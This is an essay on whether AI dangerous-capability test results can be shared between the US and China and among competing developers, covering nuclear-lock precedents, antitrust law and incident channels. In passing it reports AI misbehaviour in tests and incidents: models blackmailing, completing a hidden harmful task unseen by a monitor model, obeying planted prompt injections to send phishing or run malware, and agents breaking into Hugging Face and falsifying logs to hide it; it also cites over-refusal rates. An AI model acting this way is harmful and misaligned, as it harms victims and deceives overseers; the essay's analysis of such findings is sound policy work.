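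A rival wouldn't know whether the test had been honest. The two governments could prevent some kinds of cheating by jointly generating a random number to decide which tasks from a large set the model attempts, so that the developer couldn't pick only the easy ones. The developer could also provide a fingerprint of the model's weights. If it later published the weights, anyone could confirm that they belonged to the tested model and repeat the test. This check wouldn't work for a developer that never publishes its weights.

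A sealed record also doesn't help someone who needs a warning now, but it is more useful for building a reputation. If American reports proved accurate each time Beijing opened one, Chinese officials would have better reason to believe the next report before they could check it.

### Locks for a rival's weapons

A rival that believes a result still has to decide what to do with it. In "Keep Your Enemies Safer" (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines a comparable case, in which the United States considered helping other countries guard their nuclear weapons with permissive action links. These locks prevent anyone from detonating a weapon without the right code, which protects against thieves, rogue officers and, in some circumstances, accidents.

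The United States began putting these locks on its nuclear weapons in Europe in the early 1960s and soon told the Soviet Union how they worked. John McNaughton, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, described them in a public speech in December 1962. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. The United States shared the idea and the basic design, but not the devices or its codes.

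China reportedly asked about the locks in the early 1990s, and the Clinton administration turned it down. After the attacks of September 2001, Bush administration officials considered offering them to Pakistan because they feared terrorists might steal its weapons. David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* in 2007 that the administration had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its weapons, including with helicopters and night-vision goggles, but had withheld the locks. In both cases officials worried about revealing too much about American weapons. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to launch if it felt more in control of them.

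Pakistani officials suspected that American locks would contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. A country that distrusts its helper can build its own version from a description, but it has to take a device largely on trust. This favors sharing test findings over safety software, since a Chinese developer can act on a finding without installing anything made in America.

Ding's explanation for the difference is partly technical. A simple lock can be explained in a speech, but later locks were built deep into the weapon. Helping someone else design one takes long, detailed conversations between specialists, who need to know and trust each other to help without giving away secrets. American and Soviet scientists had some contact even in the early 1960s. Chinese weapons scientists had much less contact with the Americans when China asked for help, and Pakistani scientists had hardly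 any.

Trust explains these cases better than hostility does. The Soviet Union got the information despite being America's most dangerous enemy, while Pakistan didn't, although it was officially an ally against terrorism. The explanation also fits post-Soviet Russia. American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together on nuclear safety and security in the 1990s, and Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos at the time, has traced much of that relationship to the Joint Verification Experiment. But the cases are few and differ in other ways, so it is hard to separate the effects of trust from those of complexity or law. Pakistan, for example, had never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made American help legally awkward.

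If Ding is right, a finding that a model has crossed a danger threshold should be easy to share because it can be stated in one sentence. Elicitation methods are more like the later locks, which were harder to share. The prospects for closer cooperation are better than relations between the two governments suggest. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign collaborator with American researchers on AI safety papers, and has held that position since. Most of those researchers are presumably academics who have never seen a classified test, but the same was true of many of the scientists who first discussed arms control with the Soviets.

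### Whether AI safety works like a lock

The comparison with nuclear locks is imperfect because a lock adds nothing to a bomb's explosive power, while making an AI model safer may also make it more useful. RAND gives the example of research into how models work internally, which is mainly meant to check that they are safe but has occasionally suggested more efficient designs. Such designs would especially help Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips.

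RAND also worries that sharing "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organizations "drive faster and more dangerously." An army that trusts its AI is more likely to use it in weapons, where a remaining fault could start a crisis. The same concern arose over sharing nuclear locks with Pakistan, so even a device that adds no explosive power was not entirely harmless.

This objection is strongest against sharing methods for making models safer. It applies less to dangerous-capability results, which reveal a problem but not how to fix it. A Chinese developer that learns of the problem could delay a release, remove hazardous material from its training data or guard its weights more closely. It could also offer the capability to the Chinese military.

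Whether a rival uses the results for safety probably depends on who is in danger and who could use the ability. Soviet leaders had a selfish reason to want locks on nuclear weapons, since a rogue officer with one threatened them too. Chinese leaders have the same kind of reason to act on evidence that a model might escape its developer's control. They also have little use for a model that helps novices make pathogens, because a government can hire experts. And they have good reason to keep such a model from terrorists.

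Cyber results are the most likely to help a rival's military, because a model that can break into corporate networks is useful to an intelligence agency. A Chinese developer might respond to a worrying cyber score by restricting public access while its government kept the full model. That would protect Americans from criminals who might otherwise have downloaded the model, but not from the Chinese state.

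RAND therefore prefers to start with less technical subjects, such as how to manage risks, where to set danger thresholds and how to report incidents. It adds that the United States could learn from China in return. In January 2025, when RAND was writing, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, which American policymakers were still discussing.

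## Sharing between competing developers

American developers could exchange test results with one another even if relations between the United States and China don't improve. They work under the same laws, and a leak from OpenAI to Anthropic doesn't give a foreign government dangerous capabilities. They still share fairly little, partly because each wants to protect its business and partly because American antitrust law can restrict what competitors share.

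### Whether a company may keep its results secret

The best defenses of state secrecy don't fit companies well. Mokrosinska derives a government's right to keep secrets from its democratic authority, which a company like Anthropic doesn't have. A government can at least claim that it hides a test result to protect the public, but a developer may be protecting its sales. Secrecy isn't always more profitable, though. Anthropic got a great deal of publicity by announcing what Claude Mythos Preview could do.

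Companies rely on trade secrecy instead. American law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This protection suits elicitation methods and test tasks, which are expensive to develop and easy to copy. The bare finding that a model is dangerous fits much less well, because hiding it is valuable partly because it keeps other people unaware of a risk to themselves.

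Full test records could also help a competitor with distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee that distillation can pass on the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He was worried about foreign rivals, but an American competitor could do the same with a large set of test logs.

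Pesticide law has dealt with a similar conflict. Manufacturers must give the Environmental Protection Agency the results of costly safety tests, and the agency may rely on them when a competitor applies to sell a similar product. Monsanto argued that this took its property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that the data were property, but held that the agency's use of them was not a taking if the company knew the rules when it submitted the data. The company that paid for tests on a new ingredient gets ten years of exclusive use, and for some years afterwards competitors who rely on the tests must offer to pay that company. The public can ask to see the safety data, but the agency may not knowingly give them to foreign or multinational producers.

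Trade secret protection therefore doesn't give a company an absolute right to withhold a safety test. Congress could write similar rules for AI, though ten years of exclusive use would be far too long for results that go out of date in months.

### The 2025 pilot

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models, and in August both published what they found. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) is Anthropic's account. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's API, the interface that outside programmers pay to use, and each relaxed some of the filters that would have blocked the tests.

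Anthropic had one of its own models play the user in about 1,000 simulated conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack, and usually the simulated user only had to ask. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things but took more persuading. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious, though o3 was also the most likely to refuse harmless requests, at only about 4% of these extreme scenarios. In a separate test, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of trials, compared with 1% for o4-mini. Anthropic had modified that test for these two models, so the figures can't be compared directly with Claude's.

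OpenAI (2025) tested whether models make things up and found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. Both Claude models matched o3's perfect score on one test of keeping a password secret. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), although mistakes by the automatic grader explained some of the difference.

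Nearly all of these tests measured what the models were inclined to do. A model that agrees to describe a weapon may get the details wrong, and neither company set out to measure how much the models' answers would help a real attacker. The main exception was Anthropic's sabotage test, in which a model has to do a harmless job and a harmful one at the same time without another model noticing. The Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's. But Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to their own software, which discards a model's hidden reasoning between steps and may handicap models that depend on it.

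When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in simulated conversations, the models had to use tools through a text format that Anthropic had designed for Claude. This caused problems, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of the transcripts. Even a competitor with expert testers may be bad at eliciting what an unfamiliar model can do.

A competitor also has a reason to make the other company look bad. Anthropic still concluded that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well overall as its own models, or better, which is more convincing than the same conclusion from OpenAI would have been. To catch misunderstandings, the two companies exchanged results before publishing them.

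But neither company gave up much, because customers had been using these models for some time and anyone with an account could have run similar tests, except those the filters blocked. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take so much organizing, and thought publishing test materials would reach more people. OpenAI thought more standardized testing software would make future rounds easier, and that government institutes such as CAISI and AISI could help with this.

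### What the Forum's members exchange

OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025 with the Frontier Model Forum's other four members, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers flaws such as jailbreaks, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and worrying capabilities, including help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The last category is broad enough to include dangerous-capability test results.

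The Frontier Model Forum's progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, says that members have used the agreement. Its examples are security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. But it doesn't say whether any member has told the others that an unreleased model crossed a danger threshold.

Competing developers have more reason to share jailbreaks than the results of dangerous-capability tests. One company's jailbreak may work on another's model, so every participating company gains from a shared list, and a company loses nothing when a competitor fixes its safeguards. Competitors also benefit from learning that an unreleased model is unusually good at hacking, but they learn about a coming product at the same time.

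The Frontier Model Forum requires recipients to use shared information only for safety and security, such as detecting attacks or improving their tests. A company can follow this rule fairly easily with a list of jailbreaks, which it can keep within its security team. The rule is harder to follow with capability results, because managers who hear that a competitor is ahead can't forget it when they plan their next model.

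The Forum also advises governments not to make companies report to regulators what they share with each other, since they would then share less. That is probably true, but without such a rule, six companies could know about a danger that no regulator had heard of. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, isn't a member, and neither is any Chinese developer. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier developers, but it hasn't named any.

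### A second round that stalled

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed testing each other's models again, this time under a legally binding agreement. They got as far as involving their lawyers. Under the proposed terms reported in Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

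OpenAI and Anthropic did not conclude the agreement, but some outlets wrongly reported that they were still negotiating. The original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, put the near-deal in the past. Wallstreetcn reported in its Chinese headline that the companies "are in talks", and Rai (2026) made the same mistake in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*.

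The promise not to keep data was presumably meant to prevent distillation, but a tester that deletes its transcripts has little evidence if the other company disputes a finding. Limiting the tests to released models would have protected future products, but any warning would have come after customers had the model.

### Why antitrust law discourages these exchanges

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price fixing almost automatically, but they usually judge exchanges of information under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

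Competitors who know one another's plans may compete less. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that cartel members struggle to stick to an agreed price because each can secretly undercut the others, so a cartel lasts longer if its members can detect cheating. Fudenberg and Koh make a similar argument about pacing AI, that developers will hold back only if each can quickly see whether the others are speeding up. The information that would best help developers slow down for safety would therefore also worry antitrust lawyers most.

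Regulators have traditionally worried more about current and future plans than about old data, and more about individual companies' figures than about averages. Applied to AI, those principles suggest a rough ranking:

| What one developer tells another | Likely concern | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that works on both companies' models | Low | Helps both companies fix a fault |
| Scores for a released model | Low | Competitors can measure much of this themselves |
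| An unreleased model crossed a danger threshold | Moderate | Reveals something about a coming product |
| Training progress and release dates | High | Lets companies match one another's pace |
| A promise to delay a release if others do too | Very high | Is itself an agreement to limit competition |

In 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The outgoing Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a piece in the newsletter aicentral. The two agencies took comments on a replacement from February to May 2026 but had not issued one when the piece was published.

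Losing the guidelines may matter less to the largest developers than it seems. The guidelines' general safe zone covered collaborations with up to 20% of a market, and the Forum's members together almost certainly have more than that. The International Center for Law and Economics has proposed a 25% limit for joint research, which would probably exclude them too. But the guidelines also explained how officials would judge collaborations outside the safe zone. Meserole asked Congress for similar clarity about which security information companies may exchange under antitrust and export control law.

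The 2015 law that the government cited when it withheld its testing framework also protects companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information about cyber threats and defenses. A developer could probably rely on it to warn competitors about an unpatched software flaw, but would find it much harder to argue that a model's score on a biology test is information about a cyber threat.

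### The suit over slowing down

On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged conduct (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

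The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents. On 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for developers to pace themselves, and the heads of the other companies said they agreed. He also wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present the talk of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk.

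The plaintiffs in the lawsuit don't object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*), but they argue that the law doesn't let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

The Supreme Court ruled similarly in 1978, when it struck down the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on members competing on price. The society had argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. This precedent weighs against an agreed slowdown, even a sincere one. But the engineers had a written rule, and the AI companies could reply that praising an essay doesn't commit anyone to do anything.

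The court disputes reported so far have been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and take its part of the case to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November a judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

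The suit is about the pace of development, and a company could tell competitors about a dangerous result without agreeing to slow down. A cautious company lawyer might still advise against sharing it. If two developers compare alarming results in March and both delay their models in April, a plaintiff will suggest that they agreed to the delay. Amodei's experience also suggests that a public question about whether an exchange is legal can end up in the complaint.

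### When a safety test keeps competitors out

Shared tests can also harm companies that have no part in designing them. The newsletter aicentral argues that developers who help decide how safe a model must be can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. It also cites an April ProMarket analysis of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving selected organizations access to Mythos Preview. According to that analysis, the arrangement could violate the Sherman Act, and AI companies have a history of exaggerating security risks to justify restricting their models.

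Companies have used safety standards to keep out competitors before. In 1980, an American fire safety association was about to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code, which many local governments adopted as law. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies.

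A developer could do something similar without packing a meeting. Suppose five large developers agree on a test that costs $5 million to run. That is 0.1% of a $5 billion budget but 10% of a $50 million one, so a small developer might be unable to afford it. The format of a test can also favor the company that wrote it. Anthropic's text format only complicated the 2025 results, but if passing had been a condition of release, OpenAI's models would have been at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to safety.

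Cooperation between competitors can slow safety work. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research program on pollution controls to make sure that none of them had to install the devices before the others. The carmakers settled without admitting to this.

The usual proposal is that developers exchange results through a neutral body, which can choose the tests and leave out commercial details. This deals well with biased tests if the developers don't control the body, but only partly with the legal risk of exchanging information. Federal guidance for hospitals once protected surveys of prices and wages if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, and no one could identify a participant's figures. The Justice Department withdrew that guidance in 2023 and later that year sued Agri Stats, a company that collects detailed data from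 meat processors and sells them reports on the whole industry. Using a third party therefore doesn't guarantee that an exchange is legal. Many AI warnings would also come too late after a three-month delay, since Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack three months after Mythos Preview did.

A legal exemption would be safer. The newsletter mentions a proposal in Lawfare for Congress to protect cooperation on safety. Companies can already ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. An exemption could cover test results and weaknesses in safeguards but leave out prices, customers and release dates. But it would remove only the legal risk, so it wouldn't help a small developer that couldn't afford the agreed test unless it also required larger competitors to make the test affordable.

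### Evaluators inside each company

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Rai reports that OpenAI was willing to give evaluators the kind of access an employee has. If that includes unreleased models and internal records, the evaluators would see far more than Anthropic or OpenAI saw in the pilot.

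| | A competitor as tester | An embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Released ones, in both the pilot and the proposed second round | Unreleased ones too, if access is really like an employee's |
| What the tester could gain | Product ideas and training data | Little, unless staff later join a competitor |
| Reason to go easy | The other company is testing its models too | The company could end the arrangement |
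| Reason to look hard | Finding a competitor's faults | A reputation for finding faults |
| Who learns of a problem first | The competitor | The developer that can fix it |

An embedded evaluator seems a better choice than a competitor for testing unreleased models. No developer wants a competitor's staff reading its logs, and an evaluator who is there every week can notice a dangerous ability before formal tests begin. Competitors are still useful for testing released models, because they have experience building frontier models and don't rely on the developer for work. They may catch things that embedded evaluators miss or overlook because they have grown too friendly with the developer's staff.

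Embedding evaluators at one developer doesn't by itself keep its competitors informed. Evaluators at OpenAI might find that a new training method has made a model much better at designing pathogens, and Google might be about to use the same method. The evaluators could warn Google to check for that ability without sharing the scores or the method, though Google might guess that the warning came from OpenAI.

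The evaluators could also tell each company whether the others were keeping to a slower pace, as Fudenberg and Koh's model requires. That would mean monitoring an agreement among competitors, so the companies would probably need the waiver that Amodei asked for. A warning about pathogens would be much easier to defend in court, as long as Google decided for itself how to respond.

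## What the United States and China have agreed to exchange

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents and to keep discussing AI's risks. An American official has said he expects them to compare ways of testing models, but neither government has promised to send the other any test results. News reports tend to blur these distinctions.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

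The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi had arranged them at a summit the previous November. The two delegations issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. There was no second round. When Biden and Xi met again in November 2024, they agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

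In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new AI dialogue between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles AI relations with China, said the two governments would set up a "protocol", especially to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". He and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session during trade talks in New York and Washington on 20–23 September, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* described the November talks as "inaugural", but the White House wrote of the "next exchange", which fits the Chinese ministry's account better.

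Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, and each government then published its own short account. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", or super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, describes the same two measures in nearly the same terms but calls the technology AI.

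Bessent went further in a speech in New York on 10 November, saying that Washington expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before developers release them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report on the same speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says the governments are still establishing that channel, more than six weeks after the summit.

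Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told reporters that the two had agreed to create some common safety mechanisms but did not give enough detail to show what he meant, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. Bessent said that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this understanding.

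By then, the two sides had confirmed their next AI session for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網. So when the leaders left Shenzhen, Bessent expected the governments to exchange testing methods, but they had not yet done so.

Holding the dialogue within the trade talks gives it senior leaders and regular meetings, which the Geneva talks lacked, but also exposes it to disputes over tariffs and chips. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In May, Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested keeping chip exports out of the AI talks to improve the atmosphere. The same two officials lead both sets of talks, even if the agendas are separate.

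### Warnings, methods and results

The three kinds of exchange have got to very different stages:

| What one side would send | Example | Written agreement | What officials have said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of an incident | A model has escaped and is breaking into hospital networks | Both governments agreed in September to set up a channel | Bessent: each side will be able to alert the other to serious incidents |
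| Testing methods | How long testers should work before they call a model safe | None | Bessent: "we also expect to exchange best practices" |
| Test results | An unreleased model can take over a simulated corporate network | None | Trump: "I'm not looking to open it up" |

An AI-generated summary above the Straits Times story described a dialogue that "will share testing methods", but Bessent expressed only an expectation, and his phrase "best practices" is less specific. A best practice could be harmless, such as advice to test a model with its safeguards off, which the American and British institutes have already published. It could also be an elicitation method that would improve a Chinese model. Bucknall and colleagues' risk ratings support starting with the first kind.

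Two governments can share all their testing methods and agree on how to test a model for biological skills without telling each other what any model scored.

After the September summit, Trump told reporters why he was holding back: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but didn't explain how he got that figure. It is well above AISI's and Epoch AI's estimates of four to eight months in general ability, though those estimates measure the lag of open-weight models. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a large lead makes it safe to reveal capabilities, whereas Trump saw the lead as a reason not to. He has a point if sharing would shrink the lead, as sharing elicitation methods could, but reporting only whether a model crossed a threshold would shrink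 it much less.

He may also have been talking about technology in general rather than test results. The remark rules out less than it seems to, but it does little to encourage American officials to share test results with Beijing.

### What would count as an incident

Stan notes that the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. That threshold could exclude many incidents, such as one in which a model escapes but does little damage.

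In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, three American specialists suggest what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks using AI, and says anything affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

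The July break-in at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test, since OpenAI's agents entered the company's computers without permission and those computers are in effect internet resources. It is doubtful that the break-in would meet Chan's test, because it caused no harm on the scale of a hospital closure. The two governments could support an incident channel and still disagree about whether the best-known AI incident of the year should be reported through it.

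Chinese negotiators seem to have noticed the problem. 世界新聞網's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向* reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out three aims for the November talks, citing people involved on the Chinese side. The governments would first classify and grade AI risks, including by deciding which model behaviors count as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, and with what information. The third, broader aim is for China to participate fully in discussions of AI and for more countries to be heard. The account argued that the two sides can't coordinate later if they can't agree on what a major risk is.

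Grading risks would also help with sharing test results. If both governments defined a dangerous biological capability the same way, one could tell the other that a model had it without explaining the test from scratch. But the incidents mentioned in the account are ones such as a model going out of control or escaping, and it contains no proposal for either side to report what a model could do while it remains under control.

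The nuclear accident convention has the same gap, since it covers accidents but not worrying test results. If a test showed that an unreleased model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the finding would not obviously belong on the incident channel, even though it might be the most useful warning either side could send. If the model escaped during the test, the escape would belong there, and reporting it might also reveal the finding.

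Yeni Şafak reports that Bessent said future talks could cover how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons skills to non-state groups. The two countries would find it hard to discuss those skills usefully without saying something about which models have them, so this part of the dialogue seems the most likely place for a first exchange of findings.

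### What each government knows about its own companies

A government can share only the incidents it knows about. Triolo argues that before the channel can work, both governments must require their own large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He also thinks each would need technical staff to run the channel, perhaps at an existing safety institute.

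American companies have some reporting duties, but mostly to states. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The office may pass reports to the federal government but doesn't have to. The definition is also narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably have to qualify under another category. That category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify, because the agents falsified logs to try to hide their activity.

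A company can't report what it hasn't noticed. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were probably responsible to 20 July. Even with a working channel to Beijing and a rule requiring OpenAI to report immediately, Washington would have learned who was responsible a week late. In a faster attack, the victim's country would need a warning before anyone knew whose system was attacking it, and a government might be reluctant to send that warning to a rival.

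The US government knows more about AI capabilities than about AI incidents. CAISI and the intelligence agencies can test models from all five major American developers before release, though the companies take part voluntarily. The government therefore probably holds dozens of results that would interest China. It has withheld most of its new results from the public since June.

Beijing's position is roughly the reverse. By early 2025, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, according to RAND. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. A company that offers a chatbot to the public must first assess it and register it with the authorities. However, most of the risks on the official checklist concern what the chatbot says, such as politically forbidden or discriminatory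 content, and the rules on public services don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally. Chinese regulators may therefore know much more about how a model answers political questions than about whether it can break into a network.

Chinese companies' own disclosures fill only part of this gap. Concordia AI found that five of the ten leading developers had reported safety test results with at least one release in the past year. The other five may have shared results privately with their government, and the five that reported may not have tested for dangerous capabilities, since a safety test can be about offensive language. DeepSeek published safety test results for its R1 model in September 2025, alongside a paper in *Nature*, but anyone had been able to download the model since January, so a warning based on those results would have come eight months too late.

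China has testers who could produce the missing results. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk analysis of both Chinese and American models, in areas that included cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. None of the models crossed the laboratory's "red lines", the level at which it considered a risk unacceptable, though it could not rule out that most of them had reached the lower warning level for biological and chemical risks. Those models are old now, but the analysis shows that a Chinese institute can produce the kind of finding an American official would understand, and that it was willing to publish one.

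### Whose models can the other side test?

American testers have used their easier access to Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, which anyone can download. In one test, it gave AI agents an ordinary task and planted malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

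CAISI also tried a common jailbreak. R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The comparison may be uneven, because a company can add filters to a model it runs on its own servers, while a downloaded model is protected only by its training. But that difference is relevant to what criminals could do with a downloaded copy. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

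The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 showed that the gap had narrowed on some tests by July 2026. It covered what a Chinese model could do, while much of the DeepSeek report covered how easily people could misuse one.

Chinese readers had reason to suspect the motives behind the DeepSeek report. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced it as proof that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", and CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives. A Chinese official could easily dismiss the jailbreak figures, even if they were accurate, because they appeared in what looked like an advertisement for American products. Earlier in 2025, when several governments restricted the use of DeepSeek's chatbot, China's Foreign Ministry accused them of politicizing trade and technology.

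China can't test American models as easily as the United States can test Chinese ones, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models closed and don't sell access to them in China. In a one-for-one swap, the United States would often receive results it could have produced itself, which is a fair reason to refuse. That reason would weaken if more Chinese developers closed their best models, as Alibaba has done with some of its own.

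Given this asymmetry, the United States could also tell Chinese developers privately what American testers found wrong with Chinese models, and it would give up very little by doing so. Such a report would disclose nothing about American models' abilities. The developer wouldn't have to trust Washington, because it could repeat the test on its own model. It would learn something about how American testers work, and American intelligence agencies would lose any weakness they wanted to use. The developer couldn't recall weights it had already published, but it could fix the fault in the next version. CAISI's public reports already provide some of this information, though a public report has to leave out the exact wording of a jailbreak that still works.

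### Reasons for distrust

American officials complain mainly that Chinese developers copy American models through distillation, by training on those models' answers. The White House has accused Chinese organizations of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Bessent told a House committee that distillation was "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

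The risk of distillation is a good reason to withhold full test records. Mythos Preview made ten attempts on the simulated network, using up to 100 million tokens each, so the logs could give someone distilling the model up to a billion tokens to train on. The risk doesn't justify withholding a one-sentence finding that the model finished the attack, because nobody can train a model on that sentence.

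After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent also called American developers' lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He did not mention warning Chinese developers about their models' weaknesses, but if he is right about the attacks, they are a reason to do that as well as to stay ahead.

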